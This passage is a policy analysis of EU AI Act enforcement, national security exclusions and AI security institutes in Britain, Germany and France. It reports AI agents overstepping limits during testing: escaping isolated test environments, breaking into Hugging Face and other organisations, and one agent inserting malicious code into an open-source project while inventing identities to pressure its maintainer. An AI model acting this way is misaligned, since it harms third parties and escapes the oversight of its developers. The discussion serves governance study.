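Governments may also want to bar a product from their own country without waiting for the Commission. Two pending cases suggest how far they may go. In the first, Estonian authorities judged that Huawei equipment in the telecoms company Elisa Eesti's networks would endanger national security. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-354/24* (2026), Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta advised the Court that member states may in principle exclude equipment for this reason, but that the measure must be proportionate and open to review by a court. In her view, the authorities have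 to assess how the operator will use the particular equipment and what risks this creates, and a general suspicion of the manufacturer is not enough. MediaLaws' *5G infrastructure, national security and EU constitutionalism* notes that the opinion relies on settled case law, including the recent *Protectus* judgment, under which the treaty does not remove national security measures from the scope of EU law.

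The second case, *Autovici*, concerns a Lithuanian law that lets the state exclude companies from public contracts on national security grounds. Mondaq's *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Strict Safeguards For National Security Exclusions* reports that the Advocate General's opinion would require evidence of a real, present and sufficiently serious threat, a reasoned decision, and full review by the courts, including an independent examination of classified material. The opinions do not bind the Court, which had not ruled on either case as of September 2026.

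Neither case is about AI, but the reasoning would probably apply to a government that barred a frontier model from its telecoms networks or public contracts. The government could act before the AI Office had finished an evaluation, which is an advantage of separate national powers. However, it would have to show that the model was dangerous in that particular use, and it might have to let a judge examine the secret evidence, so it would have less freedom than "sole responsibility" for national security seems to imply.

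### The civil liberties objections

According to Vogiatzoglou, civil liberties groups fear that the exclusion will let governments avoid the Act's protections by labelling other activities, such as border management, as national security. Member states have no common definition of national security, and the Commission and national authorities have to police its limits until a case reaches the Court. Vogiatzoglou cites the Pegasus spyware scandal as a bad precedent of governments invoking national security to avoid EU oversight.

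Statewatch's *Cop out* criticises the Act's security exemptions more broadly, including those for police and immigration authorities. Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, argues that AI can give a discriminatory police force an appearance of technical fairness, and that removing bias from the software would not change how police or immigration officers treat people. On this view, exemptions from scrutiny are most harmful where the state has the most power over individuals.

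The exclusion is arguably narrower than its critics fear. The Act covers police work and any system that a company sells for both police and intelligence purposes. Vogiatzoglou doubts that many companies will build systems solely for national security, since the market may not be profitable, and notes that agencies may lack the money and skills to build their own. Vogiatzoglou's warning that suppliers would need both a compliant and a non-compliant version of a system seems overstated, because an intelligence service is free to buy the compliant one. Suppliers would need a second version only if the service wanted something the Act would not allow in an ordinary product, such as a model without safeguards.

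Another reply is that other laws still apply. The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exception for national security. EU data protection law covers personal data that an intelligence service obtains through a telecoms company or the police, even if the AI Act does not cover the system that analyses it.

Estonia's experience suggests that these protections work, but slowly. A court in Tallinn ordered the state to pay two men €150,000 each because it had made telecoms companies store everyone's communications data, as ERR News' *Estonian state ordered to pay €300,000 over unlawful collection of communications data* reports. The court accepted that national security can justify collecting some data, but not data on every customer. Estonian law had conflicted with EU law since a Court of Justice ruling in December 2016. Estonia's Supreme Court confirmed the conflict in 2021, but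 authorities kept requesting the data, and for more than three years neither the government nor parliament acted to resolve it.

Data protection law also does little about a model that an intelligence service uses to break into foreign computers, if no personal data of people in the EU is involved. It requires nobody to test that model or protect it from theft. This gap supports the critics' case, although their main concern is surveillance.

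People who value openness also have a reason to support separation. If intelligence services helped supervise providers, secrecy could spread from their work to the regulator's. A service that helped test a model might insist on classifying the results, and customers, researchers and members of the European Parliament would then learn less than they do now. Some providers might welcome this, because it would keep embarrassing results from the public. The services may also have their own interest in a model's dangerous abilities. A regulator that hears of a serious software flaw will want it repaired, while an intelligence service may prefer to leave it unrepaired and use it.

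Those who want closer cooperation can reply that working with cybersecurity agencies need not make the AI Office more secretive, since agencies such as Germany's BSI already publish warnings and help companies repair flaws. The Office could also take advice from an intelligence service without giving it a say over what to publish, and the Commission must in any case give a provider its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. These points answer the concern about secrecy fairly well for cybersecurity agencies, but less well for intelligence services, which could refuse to help unless the Office kept the results secret.

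## The case for leading with security institutes

An AI security institute could avoid some of the problems the AI Office has in working with intelligence services. It belongs to a national government, so an intelligence service can show it secret material under that government's rules. Because it issues no orders, it never has to defend its evidence in court against a company. If an intercept suggested that criminals had found a way round a model's safeguards, an institute with access to the model could try the method itself, tell the provider what it found and advise ministries to stop using the model, all without publishing the intercept.

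Supporters also argue that institutes can hire better people. In his June 2026 essay *Getting frontier access*, Grimm says that pay, a clear mission and fast, flexible hiring matter most in attracting AI experts to government. His model is the UK AI Security Institute, which can pay more than the British government usually does and can employ foreigners. By contrast, he says the EU's AI Office has some excellent staff but criticises its rigid pay scales, months-long hiring process and custom of recruiting in proportion from each country.

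Grimm mainly wants European security agencies and armed forces to be able to use the best American models. He wants institutes to build lasting relationships with the companies and then secure that access for their governments. This argument supports using institutes as brokers, which could conflict with their work as testers. An institute that is asking a company for a favour on the army's behalf has a reason to be lenient about the company's safety record.

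The German digital industry association Bitkom gives a fuller plan in *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026). It calls for an institute that tests frontier models, researches safeguards and writes regular assessments for the Chancellery, the National Security Council and the ministries. The institute would have no regulatory mandate. It would cover offensive cyber capabilities, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation, almost exactly the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice requires every signatory to examine. A law would later allow it to access classified material.

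Bitkom has an interest in this design. It says its members include nearly all the industry's global players, which would prefer a tester that cannot fine them. But Bitkom wants the institute to work closely with the AI Office, so it is not asking the EU to give up its powers. In this view, institutes "lead" by finding out what models can do and telling governments, while the regulator reserves sanctions for companies that refuse to act.

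### The British model

Britain set up its institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. According to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, the government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Bitkom describes the institute as a kind of start-up inside the government. It recruited leading researchers within its first eleven weeks and now has more than 250 staff. According to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026), it receives £66 million a year and has priority access to computing power.

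The institute began in the technology ministry. In July 2026 the government announced that it was scrapping that ministry and moving AI policy to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, as MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reports. SC Magazine UK confirms that the institute moved too. The institute is now closer to the people who decide on national security, but the speed of the move also suggests that ministers can easily rearrange a body that wasn't established by law.

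The UK AI Security Institute has close ties to security agencies. It works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and its criminal misuse team works with the Home Office. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that in 2025 the institute hired its interim director from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. His successor, Henry de Zoete, is a long-standing government adviser who helped set up the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

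The institute has no legal power over developers, so it cannot demand access to a model, delay a release or order better safeguards. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether the government planned to give it statutory powers, the minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The institute therefore relies on voluntary agreements with the companies, and for some time these worked well. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that it was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

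Outsiders learn less about this work than they would about a regulator's formal decisions. The government told Parliament in January 2026 that it does not provide ongoing updates on which models the institute tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that it had waited almost two months for confirmation of a meeting it had requested.

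The testing also carries risks. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, describes an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents that the institute was evaluating acted without authorisation on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The institute had given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. To their credit, the institute's own staff discovered the problem, disclosed it and set out to change their testing practices, but Wählisch argues that an institute also needs an independent process for reviewing serious incidents.

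### Germany's institute

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Germany promised to support such institutes. Its National Security Council, a cabinet body under the chancellor, decided on 8 June 2026 to create one. By then, Mythos had alarmed German officials by finding software flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades, and the government had at first been unable to get access to it. According to dpa-AFX's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*, the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wanted world-class experts who could test new models quickly and advise the government, and he cited the British institute as an example to follow.

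The government planned to start with a "virtual" institute rather than wait to build a new organisation. In this first phase, staff and structures would come from two existing agencies, the BSI and the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates markets such as telecoms and energy. The interior and digital ministries share the lead. In early August, a spokesperson for the digital ministry said that this core was already working, as Pralle and colleagues report. On 31 August, the two ministries announced that the institute, named AISI Deutschland, had started work in Berlin.

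The BSI handles "security", which dpa-AFX explains as protecting an AI system and its data against attack and misuse. The Federal Network Agency handles "safety", which concerns unintended errors, such as a self-driving car detecting an obstacle too late or a medical AI missing a tumour.

These examples are clear because they involve finished products with one purpose. The distinction is harder to make for a general-purpose model, as dpa-AFX notes. In tests during 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into the computer systems of real companies. Nobody had intended this, so it looks like a safety failure and a matter for the Federal Network Agency. But the result was a cyberattack, which is the BSI's speciality. Understanding such a case requires working out both why the model went beyond its task and how it got through the company's defences.

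Loss of control raises the same difficulty more generally, since a model might well escape human control by exploiting software flaws. Invest in Berlin, the capital's business promotion site, describes the two agencies as examining cyber risks and loss of control together, which is probably the only sensible approach. Help with biological weapons also fits the division badly. Because it is misuse, it belongs to security under dpa-AFX's definition, but the BSI's expertise is in computers, not pathogens.

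### A regulator inside the institute

The choice of agencies also complicates the promise that the institute will not regulate. On 29 July 2026, a month before the announcement in Berlin, a new law made the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) Germany's main supervisor under the AI Act. Its new duties include monitoring AI systems in areas such as education and critical infrastructure, enforcing the Act's bans within its field and receiving complaints (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). The BSI has enforcement powers in information security. According to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law*, it is also a notifying authority for high-risk systems under the AI Act, so it helps decide which organisations may check these systems.

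One half of the institute's core is a market regulator and the other is a cybersecurity agency with some regulatory tasks. This could be useful because people who understand the AI Act and people who understand cyberattacks would look at the same model in the same building, which might close some of the coordination gaps between the two systems. The BSI has said that the institute will not regulate or carry out market surveillance.

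A company might still worry about where its information will end up. The Commission enforces the duties on systemic risk, so the Federal Network Agency cannot itself fine a provider for breaching them. But Pralle and colleagues point out that the agency may ask the Commission to use its powers over a model where this is necessary and proportionate to the agency's own supervision. A developer that confides a weakness to the institute could therefore face questions from the Commission. They suggest that the institute should pass only general findings to its two parent agencies, and no confidential details about individual developers. That would be difficult in the first phase, when the institute largely consists of those agencies, because officials cannot easily forget what a company has told them.

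France's institute, INESIA, which the government announced in January 2025, is also a network of existing bodies rather than a new organisation. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security steers it together with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise. Its members are the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement and testing laboratory, and PEReN, a group of state experts who give technical help to regulators. INESIA thus has some connection to regulation, but it does not put a market regulator like the Federal Network Agency in charge of half the work.

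### Mandate, legal form and pay

Much about the German institute was still undecided in autumn 2026, including its mandate. The National Security Council's decision seems to have been mainly about cybersecurity. The August announcement went further and asked the institute to assess AI's opportunities as well as its risks, and to share findings with business and civil society. Bitkom wants it to stay out of labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics because other bodies deal with these. Wählisch contrasts this with a proposal from researchers, including some at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, that would cover privacy, ethics and the use of AI at work, in hospitals and by the police. CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* presents that proposal as a "roof" that would link the BSI, the Federal Network Agency, AI companies, industry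 and science.

It is also unclear which models the institute should study. Pralle and colleagues argue that it should look beyond the AI Act's systemic risk category to specialised models that could be just as dangerous, such as genome models that might help someone design a pathogen. This is one of the better arguments for a national institute, because a security body has no reason to exclude a dangerous model for not being "general-purpose". They also warn that too broad a definition could leave the institute's staff with too much to cover.

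The government said in July 2026 that it could not yet give details of the institute's permanent legal form. Bitkom wants a limited company owned by the federal government, and Pralle and colleagues also find this promising. The main attraction is flexibility on pay. German rules normally forbid a federally funded body to pay its staff more than comparable federal employees earn. SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation, is a state-owned company, and its own law lets it make exceptions to this rule for compelling reasons. The law also lets it manage 30% of its annual federal funding more freely, for instance by carrying money over to the next year. The institute would need similar legislation, because becoming a company would not automatically give it these freedoms.

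Proposals for the institute's budget range from €60 million a year to at least €75 million. Bitkom asks for at least €100 million over the first two years and at least €75 million a year after that, but would release the money only as the institute succeeds in hiring top people. This condition is sensible because even a well-funded institute would be of little use without good testers.

In a proposal for the federal government's digital summit, the TÜV-Verband called for the institute to gradually become an independent body with a clear mandate. The association represents Germany's technical inspection organisations, which test cars and industrial plants. It wants testing to begin during a model's development and to take place before the model reaches the market. Independent inspection organisations would do much of the technical work, so the association's members would stand to gain business.

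### Are companies more open with bodies that cannot fine them?

Companies have reason to be more candid with a security institute than with the Commission, because showing the Commission a weakness may give it evidence for a fine, while an institute offers expert help with fixing it. The best evidence for this comes from the British AI Security Institute's tests of safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute says that both companies gave it in-depth access, including tools and safeguard details that were not public, and that this helped its evaluations.

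That is good evidence that companies will share sensitive material with a body that cannot punish them, but it doesn't show that they would have refused a regulator. The institute was describing its own successful partnership, and the companies published their own accounts alongside it, so neither had much reason to mention what was held back. No study seems to compare what developers tell regulators with what they tell institutes, and one would be hard to do so soon after the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

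Bitkom has another explanation for why companies give the British institute access to unreleased models. It says the institute's research is excellent and companies benefit from its skill. If this is the real reason, a regulator with equally good testers might get much of the same cooperation, and an institute with weak testers would get little even if it had no power to fine them. ENISA cannot fine AI developers either, and in June 2026 it still had no confirmed access to Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*.

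Events in the United States fit the candour argument badly. When Washington restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic responded by tightening its safeguards and offering the US government more early access, as IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes. In September the company let American organisations test Mythos 5.1 before release but not the British institute. Anthropic thus offered more to the government that had just shut it out of foreign markets than to a friendly institute with no powers. This is one company in one year, but it suggests that power over a company can increase access as well as reduce it.

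The argument is more persuasive about access to engineers' doubts than about access to models. The Commission can order a provider to hand over a model's weights, but it cannot order an engineer to mention an odd result that nobody yet understands. Engineers probably mention such results more freely to a fellow researcher than to an official building a case. The Commission has admitted that it learned of some AI incidents from the press, which may reflect this reluctance, although it also blamed the companies' own ignorance.

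Wählisch observes, however, that an institute that criticises a company too forcefully could endanger its future access. Companies can also mention government testing in their reports without saying what the testers found or whether the testers were satisfied with the companies' response. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* calls the British institute one of the most direct critics of how frontier agents behave. In August the institute reported unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI agents in its tests. Soon afterwards, Anthropic left it out of the Mythos 5.1 tests. Anthropic has not confirmed why, and American policy is at least as likely an explanation as annoyance at the institute's criticism.

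### What happens when a company or government says no

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026. It was the company's first model that the British institute had not been able to test before release, according to IT Pro, although the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about the same time. Three weeks later, the institute's access to both companies' new models was in question. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a *Politico* report that the White House had asked the companies not to share Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with the institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told *Politico* that this was the policy for every new frontier model. The companies had not confirmed the request when Kelly wrote.

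The request follows from a wider American policy. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a June 2026 executive order that provides for a voluntary US government preview of certain models before any other trusted partner sees them. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports British fears that the US government alone will end up reviewing frontier models.

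This is a serious problem for anyone who wants European institutes to lead. Britain had the best-known institute in the world, a close alliance with the United States and years of good relations with both companies, yet it could not count on seeing a model before its release. A new German institute has none of this history. Supporters can reply that a delay is not a ban, and that an institute can still do useful work on a model after its release. The AI Office might fare little better against an American ban, but unlike an institute, it can insist on testing a model that is on sale in the EU when only the company objects.

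Giving every member state its own institute would also be difficult. If each of the 27 spent what Bitkom wants Germany to spend, the total cost would be about €2 billion a year. If each institute were the size of Britain's, they would need nearly 7,000 specialists in total. Small states could manage with much less, but a handful of people cannot test a frontier model properly for cyber, biological and control risks. Developers would hesitate to give unreleased models to 27 separate bodies, each of which could leak them. In practice, a few large countries would build institutes and the rest would depend on what those countries were willing to share. Pralle and colleagues say that Germany itself will depend on partners abroad until its own capacity is ready.

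A final objection, from Wählisch, is that an institute without a formal route to action could produce impressive research that changes nothing. He asks which German authority could demand a correction if the institute discovered a serious threat, and when the institute would have to involve the BSI, the Federal Network Agency or the AI Office.

Security institutes can get weaknesses fixed when a company is willing to listen, as the British institute and its American counterpart have already done with Anthropic and OpenAI. A government can also act on a warning without changing the model, for example by telling hospitals which software to patch. But if a provider disagrees with the finding and keeps selling the model, someone has to give the evidence to the AI Office. The more reliably an institute does this, the more companies will treat talking to it as talking to the regulator.

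## Does the Act reach models still being tested?

A frontier model can cause harm before it is sold. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' systems. The break-ins clearly concerned police forces and cybersecurity agencies, but the AI Office's authority over them was less clear. Legislators wrote the AI Act mainly for products on the EU market, and its research exemption excludes much of what happens before a sale.

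If the exemption covers such tests, the Commission cannot use its powers to respond to some of the most worrying events so far, which weakens the case for letting it lead. If it does not, companies must meet EU duties for models that no European customer has used.

### The break-ins

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Several hundred agents took part, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. The Next Web reports that they ran on two OpenAI models, including the company's flagship, Sol.

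At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations without permission during cybersecurity evaluations. KultureGeek traces this to a configuration mistake at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, which gave the model real internet access instead of a simulation. Unlike OpenAI's agents, which overcame the barriers around them, Anthropic's model had no working barrier.

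Other cases soon became public. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) reports that OpenAI models had already escaped from a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test.

Little public information is available about the effects in the EU. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* lists European, Australian and American websites among the targets. The open letter to the European Council that Uuk summarises also refers to attacks on European IT systems. Neither account names a European victim or describes any damage, and in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic where the EU had been affected.

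### The research exemption

Under Article 2(1), the Act applies to companies that place an AI *system* on the market or "put it into service", which includes supplying it for their own use in the Union. For general-purpose *models*, the article mentions only placing on the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company could therefore argue that a model still being tested is not yet legally a general-purpose AI model, and that nobody has duties for it under Article 55.

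The research exemption has two parts, one based on a model's purpose and the other on when the activity takes place. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models built and put to use for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service.

The most detailed study of these provisions is *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* by Pistillo (2025), who works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. He reads Article 2(6) narrowly because of the word "sole". Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with product-oriented research, which loses its protection once the resulting system is in use. A company that trains a model to sell it, or to improve what it sells, is not doing research for its own sake.

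Pistillo looks for the boundary in the EU's chemicals law, which also treats scientific research more lightly than product research. Under that law, scientific research must take place under controlled conditions and use less than one tonne of a substance a year. An AI equivalent might be a small model that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the fault in isolation. By this comparison, an agent that broke into another company was plainly not under controlled conditions, so the developer would have trouble calling the exercise scientific research.

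The comparison has limits, as Pistillo acknowledges. The Large Hadron Collider is an enormous project and still scientific research, and privately funded technological development counts as scientific research under EU data protection law. A new training method could also be both a scientific result and the basis of next year's product. But OpenAI and Anthropic would probably not need to argue about these distinctions, because Article 2(8) is the better defence for a company that was testing a future product. It requires only that the work came before the model's release.

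The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. This definition fits a planned trial with real users better than an unintended escape. Anthropic's evaluations come closer to the definition because they ran on the live internet, though only by mistake.

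### Duties before release

The best argument that the Act covers models still being tested is the content of its duties. Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. If the duties began only on the day of sale, the reference to development would have much less effect. The Code of Practice is more explicit. As Pistillo notes, it calls for measures throughout a model's life, including development before it reaches the market. Signatories such as OpenAI and Anthropic promise to continue development only if they find the risks acceptable.

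Article 55 also requires adversarial testing, so the Act may itself require a cyber evaluation. It would be odd if the Act did not also cover whether the provider runs that evaluation safely.

However, Article 2(8) exempts "any" testing before release, with no exception for tests the Act requires, and a voluntary code cannot extend the law. Article 55 might only require a provider to have dealt with the risks from development by the time it releases the model. Harshvardhan Pandit, of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, describes the duty similarly in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, saying developers must "have addressed" the safety risks by the time a model reaches the market.

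The Commission says that testing is not exempt, but its representatives' explanations do not quite agree. It told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said, according to The New Indian Express, that the Commission can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example.

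These statements have different consequences for security. If the duties begin with training, a company can break the law by running a dangerous test in a badly secured environment, even if the model never escapes, whereas if they begin with an escape, the AI Office has nothing to enforce until the damage has started. The text of the Act gives little support for the second reading. A provider places a model on the market by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and an agent that breaks into a company's servers has not been supplied to anyone. The official may have meant only that the AI Office will not spend time on tests that go well, which would be a sensible enforcement policy and compatible with duties that begin earlier.

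The Commission's position has two groups of critics. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) mentions lawyers who think the research exemption puts testing outside the Act's reach. Brando Benifei and the three other members of the European Parliament who want AI liability rules also argue that the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development, and that this leaves Europeans "unprotected", according to The New Indian Express. Yet Benifei has told Soares that the AI Office has the powers it needs, including powers to restrict or recall dangerous models. The two positions are compatible if he meant models already on the market, which is how he described the recall power.

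Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is more cautious than either camp. He told Soares that experts have not agreed on how the AI Office can use its powers before a model is released, because the Act is product legislation and its central concepts concern entry to the market.

### Released, unreleased and internal models

Whether the Act covers testing probably depends on which model is being tested. The Commission has its strongest case when the model is already on sale in the EU, because Article 2(8) exempts only activity before a model goes on the market. If Sol was on sale in the EU when it took part in the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI cannot easily rely on that exemption for Sol. OpenAI could still argue that the version being tested differed from the one on sale, or that the other model was mainly responsible.

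If a company plans to release a model, the duties apply on the day of sale at the latest. The Commission can then ask how the company responded to an earlier escape, and a company that had fixed nothing would be in trouble. But the wait may be long. Pistillo points out that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. A company can also abandon the model. Pandit told Soares that providers can say they have shut down one model and are using another. Pandit thinks it matters more which powers could stop such incidents from recurring. He suggests that regulators might require a provider to restrict a model's internet access until the provider has solved the safety problems.

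Some models are neither on sale nor under test but are used by the company that developed them. Pistillo's study is mainly about this practice, called internal deployment. Companies often use their most capable models internally, for example to write code or help develop the next model. He argues that the Act already covers most of this use. A model is of little practical help until the company connects it to other software, which makes it part of an AI system. Making that system available to staff in the EU counts as putting it into service. Under Recital 97, when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market, so the duties for models apply.

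Pistillo adds that any other result would be perverse, because the Act would then cover internal systems built on less capable models but not those built on the general-purpose models that cause most concern.

The argument is ingenious, but it relies heavily on a recital, which can help interpret a law but cannot override its articles. Under the same recital, the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company could claim this exception for its internal coding assistant, although the claim would be weaker if the assistant was building the company's next commercial model. The company could also keep the model away from its European staff. The Act has no provision as direct as the one in California's law, which requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks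 from the "internal use" of their frontier models.

Even if Pistillo is right, his argument does not settle the 2026 cases, because he accepts that research and testing before any internal or external deployment arguably fall outside the Act. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation rather than doing the company's ordinary work.

The hardest case for the regulator is therefore a model that a company outside the EU tests and never releases. If it broke into a European hospital's computer systems, the AI Office might be unable to do anything under the Act. In an interview in dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), Henna Virkkunen said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. But if Article 2(8) covers all testing before release, a company that followed this advice and kept testing the system would also keep it out of the AI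 Office's reach.

### What the Commission has done

Officials said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. One official left open whether the Commission, which gained its enforcement powers two days later, would follow up more formally. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, as complaining that Europe had so far responded to the Hugging Face attack with "silence".

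The Commission sent its first information requests in late August. Their safety questions covered security, external testing and how providers monitor models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but dpa reported on 9 October that Virkkunen had named OpenAI and Anthropic among them.

The European Commission confirms that, on the same day, its scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which companies had lost control of their models. According to Constantin, Virkkunen told the panel that the requests included questions about whether models run in environments they cannot escape. Virkkunen also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, Punto Informatico reports.

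On 14 October, Virkkunen said in Dublin that the AI Office had started enforcing the rules. Euronews reported the same day that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. According to Constantin's summary of that report, both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. Punto Informatico says that Virkkunen confirmed the investigation in Dublin. That seems to be a mistake, since Constantin, who quotes the speech, notes that she named neither company.

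In early November the Commission sent the two companies more specific questions. ECO reports that it asked which models had behaved unexpectedly and how many incidents there had been. A Commission spokesperson cited by Uuk said it also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. Another question was about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek.

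On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies. The Commission had announced no proceedings by early December, so the "investigation" in the October headlines was a series of information requests. Opening a formal case would bring the Commission closer to imposing a fine but would not establish that anyone had broken the law.

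Bloomberg's sources also suggested that the Commission could deal with the research exemption by treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. It would then argue that the company had not properly considered what its agents might do, and cite the break-in as evidence. This approach fits the view that duties begin with training, and it avoids the awkward claim that a model enters the EU market by attacking someone.

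The companies might also argue that the Commission cannot fine them for conduct before 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to impose fines. The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's disclosures both came before that date. The Commission could answer that the duties on systemic risk had applied since August 2025, or it could focus on what the companies did after it gained that power, such as whether they kept running similar tests without better protection.

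### A breach, a crime and a threat

A break-in by an AI agent raises separate questions for a regulator, a prosecutor and a security agency. The Commission has to decide whether the provider broke the AI Act. It would examine what the company did to foresee and prevent the agent's escape, how it protected the model and whether it reported what happened. An escape does not prove that the company broke the Act, because even a careful company may fail to foresee one. A company could also break the Act even if nobody in Europe was harmed, because Article 55 requires it to manage risks before they cause damage.

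A failure to report may be easier to prove than a bad risk assessment. Soares writes that the Commission has admitted OpenAI did not file the report that the Act required on the RubyGems incident. If the Commission believes a report was due, it must also believe that the reporting duty, at least, applied to an escape during testing. But OpenAI could reply that the exemption covers the test, or that the incident did not cause the kind of grave harm that makes it "serious" under the Act.

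Police and prosecutors handle possible computer crimes, usually in the country where the victim, the servers or the suspects are. The AI Office cannot bring a criminal case. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish intentional unauthorised access to computer systems. A court cannot convict an AI agent, so prosecutors would have to show that someone at the company had the state of mind that their national law requires. That would be difficult if, as with Anthropic, the access resulted from a configuration error. American authorities have the more obvious claim to the Hugging Face case because the company is American. ECO reports that Virkkunen told journalists several US states were also investigating, but she did not say whether these were criminal inquiries.

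Victims may want compensation whether or not there was a crime. As Gori told Soares, a manufacturer can argue under the EU's Product Liability Directive that a product left its control against its will. He asks whether it should be enough for an AI company to say it did not want this to happen, or whether someone should assess what the company did to prevent it. The Commission would face much the same question under Article 55.

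National cybersecurity agencies have to judge the threat, together with the intelligence services where a foreign state may be involved. They need to know quickly which weaknesses the agents exploited and whether hospitals or power companies have the same ones. Whether the model was on sale hardly matters for this work. Virkkunen said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that advanced AI can create tools for exploiting software flaws in minutes or hours, at a fraction of the cost of human experts. A criminal might soon have another agent deliberately do what an agent did by accident in a test. An agency can warn likely victims without deciding who was at fault.

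Whether a provider broke the law is a separate question from whether its model is a serious threat. A company that skips its risk assessment may breach its legal duties without committing a crime or harming anyone. If a well-run test goes wrong in a way that nobody could have foreseen, the provider may have broken no law, but the model may still be a serious threat. The AI Office could therefore be right to close a case on legal grounds while a cybersecurity agency is right to treat the same incident as urgent. The public or another authority might then wrongly conclude from the finding of no breach that there was no threat.

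### What a decision or ruling would settle

To issue a decision against OpenAI or Anthropic, the Commission would have to choose between its various explanations and state when the duties begin and why the research exemption did not apply. The company could challenge those reasons in court. The decision would bind only that company, but other providers would learn from it what the AI Office expects of a test environment.

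Only the EU's courts can settle what Article 2(8) means. If they ruled that the duties start with training, at least for models that a company intends to sell, the AI Office would have a firm basis for asking about containment before anything went wrong. If they ruled that all testing before release is exempt, then unless legislators amended the Act, security institutes and national agencies would have to handle that stage, mostly without the power to order changes.

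The courts could uphold a fine because Sol was already on the market, and so might not have to decide whether the Act covers unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic might also offer to make their test environments safer, and the Commission could accept those commitments and make them binding without anyone deciding whether the Act already required them.

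## Who gets access to the models, and on whose terms?

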